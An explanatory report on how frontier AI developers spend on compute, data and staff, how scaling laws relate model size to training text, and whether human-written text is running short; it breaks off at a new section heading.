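# Whether AI capability brings control of money and resources: capital and data in frontier AI development

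## What does a frontier AI developer buy, and what does it sell?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It buys compute (the work that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it), data and the time of skilled staff, uses them to make a model, and sells the use of that model. The sums have grown very fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending on this scale might lead to the leading developers controlling a large share of the world's money and resources, or to whoever already has the money controlling AI. Both outcomes depend on a chain of purchases and sales, and many things can go wrong along the way.

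*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five of these companies each had in use at the end of 2025. The estimates are in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the chip that led the surge in AI hardware sales in 2023.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents nearly all from cloud companies |
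| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents nearly all from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centers |

The intervals for the top two, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, overlap so much that either could rank first. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

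Frontier AI developers mostly sell inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Some customers pay for a subscription, while others pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. OpenAI and Anthropic also let cloud companies host their models and take a share of the revenue. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, also rents some of its data-center capacity to competitors.

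### Making a model

AI developers spend most of their research and development (R&D) money before the final training of a model begins. Researchers train small models to see which ideas work, use existing models to write synthetic data, and sometimes train a model that the company never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models at three companies with usable figures. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI, and 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Experiments also depend heavily on researchers, who have to decide what to try.

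Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of the final run, in which the model learns to predict text, usually trillions of tokens of it, and other data. It occupies one big cluster of chips for months. For GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, running 70,000 chips for 125 days would cost $420 million.

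The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward those that scored well. An RL task consists of a problem and a way to grade solutions, such as a programming exercise and the tests that a correct program must pass. Somebody has to devise both, so this stage uses up tasks and skilled labor as well as chips. It also gets less computation out of each chip, because much of the time goes to generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that RL reaches a good deal less.

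Inference for customers requires a continuing supply of chips and electricity, but no new text or tasks. Its share of compute spending varies by company and year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The estimate relies on documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter, and on a guess about how the accounts spread research costs over time. By 2025 the split was roughly even. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

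Every stage uses electricity. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. That is a little over a kilowatt for each H100 equivalent.

Epoch AI has also reconstructed Anthropic's entire 2025 budget from press reports: $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference compute, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Payments for text and RL tasks are presumably part of that last item. Revenue was $4.5 billion, less than half of what the company spent.

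### The cycle, and where it breaks

Investors covered the difference because they expected the next model to earn more. Capital buys the compute and data for a model, and the model's revenue pays for part of the next round and attracts the capital for the rest. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its prospectus for going public. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company offered about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

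A developer almost has to grow to stay at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that only earned back what it spent on training last year could pay for less than a third of this year's training.

A developer can also shorten the cycle by using its model for research, without selling anything. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI's own help. Outsiders can check the reasoning only to a limited extent because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic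 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The cycle can break at five points.

Money cannot quickly expand the supply of compute, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the rise in prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) records an increase of about 30% in the price of a chip-hour in the first months of 2026. Financing looks like less of an obstacle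 for now. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops compute from growing.

**Sometimes the input does not improve the model.** Chips can run for weeks on an idea that fails, and more text or tasks may teach the model little that is new. Developers use a large share of their R&D compute for exploration, partly to find this out on a small scale first.

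Anthropic has told investors that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) points out that the company's revenue depends mainly on how much customers use, and that many of them have made no long-term commitment. These customers can quickly reduce their usage, even when a developer is bound by a multi-year chip contract.

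If most of the cost of developing a frontier model lies in finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can avoid much of that cost. One way to learn it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. They also checked whether followers put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs and less into experiments, as they would expect if followers were copying. MiniMax's figures fit this pattern but Z.ai's do not, so the result is inconclusive. Copying has limits, because a developer with few chips still has trouble running experiments or serving many users, as Epoch AI notes. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

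**Suppliers take some of the profit.** *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That figure doesn't measure what suppliers keep, because much of the spending is for research and suppliers have costs of their own. Stronger evidence comes from Sacra, which cites the filing: Anthropic blamed its falling margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. When chips are scarce, some of what customers pay for the model goes to whoever has chips to rent.

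### The binding constraint

Which input holds a developer back? A useful way to ask is to hand the developer one more dollar and see where it would improve the model most. That input is the binding constraint. In symbols, let $Q$ be some measure of the model's quality, $x_i$ the amount of input $i$, and $p_i$ its price. An extra dollar spent on input $i$ adds

$$\frac{1}{p_i}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}$$

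to quality, and the binding constraint is the input for which this is largest. The input's share of the budget depends on $p_i x_i$, the price times the amount already bought, which is a different quantity and can easily point to a different input.

Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on a model, with $90 million going to compute and $10 million to 10,000 RL tasks at $1,000 each. The model scores 60 out of 100 on a test. It already solves nearly all of its tasks, so more practice on them teaches it little, and another $1 million of compute would raise the score only to 60.1. If the developer instead spent that $1 million on 1,000 new tasks and moved its existing chips to them, the score would rise to 60.8. Tasks are the binding constraint here, even though they account for only a tenth of the budget.

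If the price of a task rises to $10,000, the same $1 million buys 100 tasks and adds perhaps 0.08 points. That is slightly less than it would add if spent on compute, so compute becomes the constraint even though the model hasn't changed. Compute also becomes the constraint if the price stays the same but the developer buys more tasks than its chips can work through, because tasks and compute are complements, each more useful when there is more of the other.

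Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that compute cost Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries, marketing and all other spending combined. Compute is therefore their largest expense, but it is their main constraint only if an extra dollar spent on it would do more than an extra dollar spent on anything else, and accounts do not record that. Compute is also unusually easy to observe, which may be one reason public discussion dwells on it. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

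The same test works within the compute budget. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, even though the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to a shift of effort to post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include RL. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI judged that training models to reason, which relies partly on RL, was probably giving a higher marginal return than pretraining.

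A developer that could move its money freely between inputs would do so until the last dollar spent on each was equally useful, and then only its total budget would limit it. If a shortage of one input limits the developer for long, something must be stopping it from spending more on that input, such as a contract that fixes spending elsewhere or a two-year wait for a building. Sometimes the input is not for sale at all, so an extra dollar achieves nothing, and the question is how much the developer would pay for a little more if anyone were selling.

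### Four kinds of power

People who say that AI brings power can mean at least four things: a company may own a great deal of compute, have the most capable model, decide who can use that model and on what terms, or control money or people as a result of any of these. A company can have any of the first three without getting the next.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, more than OpenAI rented in total. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI's analyst regarded OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, as the two leaders in language models. Google and Meta were using much of their compute for other things, such as serving cloud customers and choosing what appears in people's feeds. A company that owns compute can also make a lot of money from AI without having the best model. SpaceX's AI division agreed to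 rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

A developer with the best model usually decides who may use it, but it can lose some of that control. If it publishes the trained parameters, as developers of open-weight models do, anyone can download and run them. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts the model, the developer may lack operational control over the machines, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes. It then presumably relies on its contract with the host to enforce its terms. Distillation bypasses the developer's decision entirely, because the copier ends up with its own model.

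Control over access to a model is worth money only when the people denied access have no alternative. A customer who dislikes one developer's terms can try another frontier developer, or an open-weight model that is somewhat weaker and much cheaper. The developer may spend most of the revenue from the customers who stay on chips. According to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a part-owner.

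Money also doesn't always bring control over people, even inside a single company. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold a class of stock that has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no vote. Its seven co-founders, through their own company, are to hold one special share that has no claim on profits but will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board, so that majority will answer to neither group.

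## How do compute and data combine to make a better model?

A developer with plenty of money and no new data can still buy compute. How much that helps depends on how well the one can make up for a lack of the other, and most work on the question starts from a formula for pretraining. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

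$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 1.88 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%. $N$ is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

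$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can always guess the next word. $A/N^a$ is the penalty for too small a model, and $B/D^b$ is the penalty for too little text. $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, while $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

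Compute comes in through an approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out how to correct it.

### Splitting a fixed budget

With $C$ fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens, since $D = C/(6N)$. Substituting this into the formula leaves the loss depending on $N$ alone:

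$$L = E + A N^{-a} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{b}$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to $N$ is zero. Multiplying that condition by $N$ and putting $D$ back in gives

$$\frac{aA}{N^a} = \frac{bB}{D^b}$$

At the best split, then, one percent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as one percent more tokens. This makes sense, because either would add one percent to the compute bill. Solving for the two quantities gives

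$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{a}{a+b}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b}}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, both outer exponents are close to one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The best ratio of tokens to parameters then barely changes with the compute budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives in detail.

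This went against the practice of the time. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers were training most of their huge models on about 300 billion tokens, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and the formula is now named after it.

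The constants in the original paper were off, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which didn't match the ratio Chinchilla itself had used. The new ones imply about 20:

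$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

With these constants, a developer with a hundred times more compute should use 10.6 times as many parameters and 9.4 times as many tokens.

Few developers now train the models they sell on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer with many customers also pays for inference, and every extra parameter makes each token more expensive to serve. Both *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) give this as the reason developers train smaller models on more text than that ratio implies. Some have used as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

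Under the refitted constants, a developer that wanted to halve the size of a one-trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, without making its loss any worse, would need 22% more training compute. That is a modest increase, given that it would cut the cost of inference roughly in half. But the developer would also need 36.7 trillion tokens, almost two and a half times as many. Because making inference cheaper in this way takes more text, a developer with many customers may run short of text sooner than the 20-to-1 rule suggests.

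Another change since 2022 is that many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters in these models no longer determines how much compute training takes.

### Adding compute without adding data

The same model has one trillion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is close to the best split for its compute. The table shows what the refitted formula predicts if the developer makes the model ten or a hundred times larger without adding new text, and what it predicts with more text.

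| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | 0.0323 | 0.0316 | 1.8811 |
| 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁶ | 0.0145 | 0.0316 | 1.8633 |
| 100 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 0.0065 | 0.0316 | 1.8553 |
| Unlimited | 15 trillion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.0316 | 1.8488 |
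| 1 trillion | 150 trillion | 9 × 10²⁶ | 0.0323 | 0.0136 | 1.8631 |
| 10 trillion | 150 trillion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 0.0145 | 0.0136 | 1.8453 |

The first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.018. The next one costs ten times as much and lowers it by 0.008. The loss can't fall below 1.8488 with this training text, however much the developer spends.

Raising the number of tokens tenfold instead brings almost exactly the same gain as raising the number of parameters tenfold, because the starting point was balanced. Adding tokens alone would also stall, at 1.8495. In the two rows with 9 × 10²⁷ operations, a developer that puts all of this compute into a larger model gets to 1.8553, while one that increases both model size and text tenfold gets to 1.8453. The first developer could not reach 1.8453 however large it made the model.

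These numbers are extrapolations, since the largest model in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters. The standard error on each exponent is about 0.02, which matters a good deal when extrapolating this far. The last decimals are not reliable and are included only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### How well can one input replace the other?

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Hold the loss constant and ask how many tokens the developer could give up in exchange for one more parameter. Call this rate $M$. When a developer has a lot of text and a small model, $M$ is high, because an extra parameter is worth many tokens. The elasticity $\sigma$ is the percentage change in the ratio $D/N$ that goes with a one percent change in $M$:

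$$\sigma = \frac{d\ln(D/N)}{d\ln M}$$

In the Chinchilla formula, $M$ is the effect of a parameter on the loss divided by the effect of a token:

$$M = \frac{\partial L/\partial N}{\partial L/\partial D} = \frac{aA}{bB}\cdot\frac{D^{\,b+1}}{N^{\,a+1}}$$

If $a = b$, this simplifies to $M = (A/B)(D/N)^{1+a}$. Taking logarithms shows that $\ln M$ rises by $1+a$ for every unit of $\ln(D/N)$, and therefore

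$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+a}$$

The two fitted exponents differ slightly, but both are close to 0.36, which makes the elasticity $\sigma$ about 0.74. An elasticity of zero would mean that the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and an infinite one would mean that either could replace the other. In formulas of this shape, if $\sigma$ is above one, enough of one input makes up for any shortage of the other, but if it is below one, there is a floor like the 1.8488 in the table. Since $a$ is positive, $\sigma$ must be below one, so parameters and data are complements.

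Model size and data are complements in a rather weak sense here. The penalties for limited model size and limited data add up, so a tenfold larger model lowers the loss by the same amount whether it has 15 trillion tokens or 150 trillion. But the relative value of the two inputs changes. For a model with 100 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, ten percent more text would lower the loss five times as much as ten percent more parameters, for the same extra compute.

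Experiments with limited data suggest that model size and data are more closely linked than the Chinchilla formula assumes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, having less text raises every model's loss by the same amount. In their experiments, it raised the loss of larger models more. They proposed a formula in which size and data interact, and it predicted runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's. If this holds for much larger models, a shortage of text hurts frontier developers more than the table implies.

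A developer with money but no new data can still improve a model by making it larger, but with quickly diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in model size costs ten times as much as the previous one and brings 45% as much improvement, so the improvement per dollar falls about 22-fold each time. To do better, the developer has to use compute to make up for the lack of new data. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this: training on the same text repeatedly, changing the training method so that a model learns more from the text, and using models to select or write text.

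### Repeating the data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much language models gain from repeated passes over the same text. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of passes. In others they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was unique.

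A few passes cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. After that, the value of repetition declined. They described the decline by replacing $D$ in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

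$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^*$ is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. This multiple cannot exceed 16, however many passes are made.

In practice, too much repetition can also make a model worse. Some of their models, such as those that made 44 passes, began to lose ground partway through training, which this formula can't represent. The problem is overfitting: the model learns the quirks of its particular texts instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, went back to the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens in full, and added a penalty for overfitting. In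 its simplest form the penalty is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

with $P$ a fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats, and it is worse for a large model with little text.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond some point it should go into a larger model trained for fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested the two formulas by training models with the size and number of passes that each formula gave for the same compute and 500 million unique tokens. The older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the newer one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The newer formula's model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the older formula's model.

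Repetition may also be worth less for large models in general. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that $R^*$ isn't constant and shrinks as the model and its supply of text grow. With their fitted constants, unlimited repetition would be worth only about a fifth of one fresh pass for the trillion-parameter model in the table. The penalty for data would fall from 0.0316 to 0.0294, whereas with $R^* = 15$ it would fall to 0.0115. Their largest model had 600 million parameters, so this is an extreme extrapolation, but it suggests that repeating data may help frontier developers less than $R^* = 15$ implies.

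These estimates depend heavily on the training recipe. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) examined the effect of batch size, the number of stretches of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one billion unique tokens. With a batch size of 512, which is common, the model performed best after 8 passes through the data, with a loss of 3.124. With a batch size of 64, it kept improving for 20 passes and reached a loss of 2.977. Further changes, such as cutting the documents into new sequences for every pass, let it improve for 32 passes and lowered the loss to 2.946. Qin and colleagues used a batch size of 512 throughout, so they may have underestimated how much a model can gain from repeated data.

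Small batches also make training slower, because the model has to make many more adjustments one after another. Min calculated that her recipe, applied to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, would take about 214 passes over the data and keep 6,144 H100 chips busy for 22.6 years. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.4 billion, roughly what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in three weeks. A frontier developer could afford the chips, but it couldn't wait 22 years. Using eight times as many chips would cut the time to about six years, but in her simulation, adding still more in the same way did not help. She calls the example illustrative, since her own largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

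### Getting more out of each token

Regularization refers to techniques that discourage overfitting. A common one is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, so the model retains only what the data keeps reinforcing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model a developer could train with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute.

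Researchers started with the standard approach of making more passes over the same data and using larger models. This soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they could achieve this way was about 3.75. They then found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, larger models always did better, and the loss fell toward an estimated floor of 3.43.

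Next they trained several models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble did better than a single larger model. Increasing both the number and the size of the models in the ensemble lowered the estimated floor to 3.17. The standard approach would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that.

That figure assumes infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each, and was still equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. In every case, extra compute brought the loss closer to a floor, and only a better method lowered that floor.

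Serving an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every request. Distillation avoids most of this. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained one small model on that text and the original data. The small model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size.

They also tried the approach on a more practical problem, teaching mathematics to an existing model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, scored slightly higher than a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. This may be most useful to developers for specialized subjects, where good text is scarce even if text in general is not.

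Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain by training models on passages with some tokens hidden as well as on normal text, on top of strong weight decay. They estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much data.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to the frontier. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the advantage to persist with more, but frontier developers use trillions. If it does persist, then under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a developer that needs only a fifth of the text can increase its compute about 29-fold before it is as short of text as it was at the start. Kim and colleagues put the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year, so this would take about two and a half years. After that, the developer would need another improvement of the same size.

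### Using compute to select or write text

A developer can also use compute on the text itself, most simply to filter it. Muennighoff and colleagues used a language model trained on Wikipedia to score web documents, kept the quarter that the model predicted best, and trained on that quarter for almost two passes. This improved results on language tests, but removing documents that overlapped with others did not. They also found that they could replace up to half of the text with computer code without hurting those results. They estimate that doubling the data with code and then making four passes would be about as good as having eight times as much text.

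Filtering out mediocre text can improve a model even when text is scarce, because training several times on a small amount of good text can work better than training once on a large amount of mediocre text. Min cites experiments by Fang and colleagues in which repeated training on filtered text beat training on the unfiltered collection, which was ten times larger.

Models can also write new training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started with 200 million tokens of web text. They had another model rewrite each document up to 32 times, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewritten versions. The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as if they had 1.48 times as much data. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this to 1.64 times. Inserting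 passages into the original that explain how each part leads to the next worked best, equivalent to having 1.80 times as much data. These gains came on top of those from ensembles.

Meta had trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that wrote the new text, on vastly more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement could come from outside knowledge. A frontier developer that has already used all the good text has no model trained on more of it to generate new data. Kim and colleagues argue that outside knowledge doesn't explain all of the improvement, partly because more capable student models gained more from the generated text, and partly because other researchers have had models improve on text that the models wrote themselves. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it directly by training a generator from scratch on the same limited text.

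Qin and colleagues are less hopeful about rewriting. It helped their smallest models more than repetition did, but their formula implies that it does almost nothing for models with 7 billion parameters or more. However, the model they used for rewriting had only 1.7 billion parameters, so its text may not have been much use for training a larger one. They also left the compute used to write the text out of their figures, so even where rewriting works, it takes more compute than those figures suggest.

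### What the formula leaves out

$D$ counts tokens regardless of their quality, so a page of a good textbook counts the same as a page of spam, and two developers with the same $N$ and the same $D$ can end up with quite different models. Developers can change $A$, $B$ and the exponents by choosing their text more carefully, which also changes the best split between $N$ and $D$. Besiroglu and colleagues note one study in which the best split had fewer tokens per parameter when the text was better.

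The formula also covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts, so there is no fixed supply of tokens to use for $D$. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate compute at this stage, using sets of a few thousand mathematics problems. With more compute, it helped to have the model make more attempts at each problem, but only up to a point. 2,048 attempts per problem, the most they tried, did no better than 512. They argue that such a limit should be expected when the starting model and the set of problems stay the same. RL tasks would then play a similar part to text in pretraining, and a developer that buys chips without finding new tasks would eventually stop making progress.

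Loss also doesn't directly measure what customers pay for. It is an average over every token, including commas and people's names, while a customer cares whether the program the model writes runs. In small models, though, loss is related to average scores on language tests. When Qin and colleagues compared the two, all their models fell on a single curve, whether they had learned from fresh, repeated or rewritten text.

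Scores on individual tests are much less predictable. The largest model that Xu and colleagues trained with hidden tokens had a loss about 0.03 lower than the same model without them. It scored ten points higher on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and almost exactly the same on PiQA, a test of physical common sense. The ten-point gain is hard to interpret because the model without hidden tokens scored 45% on BoolQ, where guessing gets 50%.

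The formula does not predict how much revenue a better test score will bring. The first tenfold increase in size in the table lowers the loss from 1.88 to 1.86. That improvement could be worth billions of dollars if it lets the model finish jobs that it used to fail, but it might be worth nothing if a competitor's cheaper model can already do those jobs.

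## Is a shortage of human-written text holding developers back?

When the supply of text is fixed, extra compute lowers a model's loss toward a floor but not below it. How close developers are to that floor depends on how much usable text exists and how much of it they already train on. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate. It estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough for training, and projected that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. That period has now begun, and text has become scarce enough to change what developers do, but pretraining has kept improving, and at OpenAI the improvement sped up in 2026.

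### Counting the text

The estimate has a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It excludes poor-quality text and counts good text more than once to allow for repeated training passes.

These two adjustments greatly increase the estimate. In a 2022 forecast, the same group counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from books, scientific papers and other curated collections. They predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can train models better than the curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The discovery that a few repeated passes do little harm raised it another two to five times. Together, these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, not far from the newer figure. They account for most of the roughly thirtyfold rise in the estimate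 over two years, rather than growth in the amount of text people had written.

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections to estimate when developers would reach the limit. One extended the past growth in the size of training sets, and the other was based on how many tokens the expected growth in compute would require. The 80% interval of the combined projection is 2026 to 2032.

The date depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Suppose a developer uses $k$ times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. A model that trains on $D$ tokens then has $N = D/(20k)$ parameters, and its training compute is

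$$C = 6ND = \frac{0.3\,D^2}{k}$$

Setting $D$ to 300 trillion gives the amount of compute at which the text runs out. Only the years in the table come from the forecast.

| Tokens per parameter | Size of model that uses all the text | Training compute (operations) | Projected year of full use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 trillion parameters | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 100 | 3 trillion parameters | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
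| 2,000 | 150 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

(The forecast's own figure for the first row is somewhat higher, 5 × 10²⁸.) A developer that keeps its models small to save on inference can run out of text with a hundredth of the compute. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's revenue and costs and found that the most profitable ratio could be as high as 2,000, depending on how much more customers would use a better model.

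A developer that had used all the available text could still improve its models by making them larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gain could equal that from increasing compute up to a hundredfold and adding text to match. The refitted Chinchilla constants give a figure of about 56-fold, regardless of how much text is available. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Kim and colleagues assume, a 56-fold increase equals about three years of ordinary progress, though the developer would need an infinitely large model to get the full gain.

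### Has the text run out?

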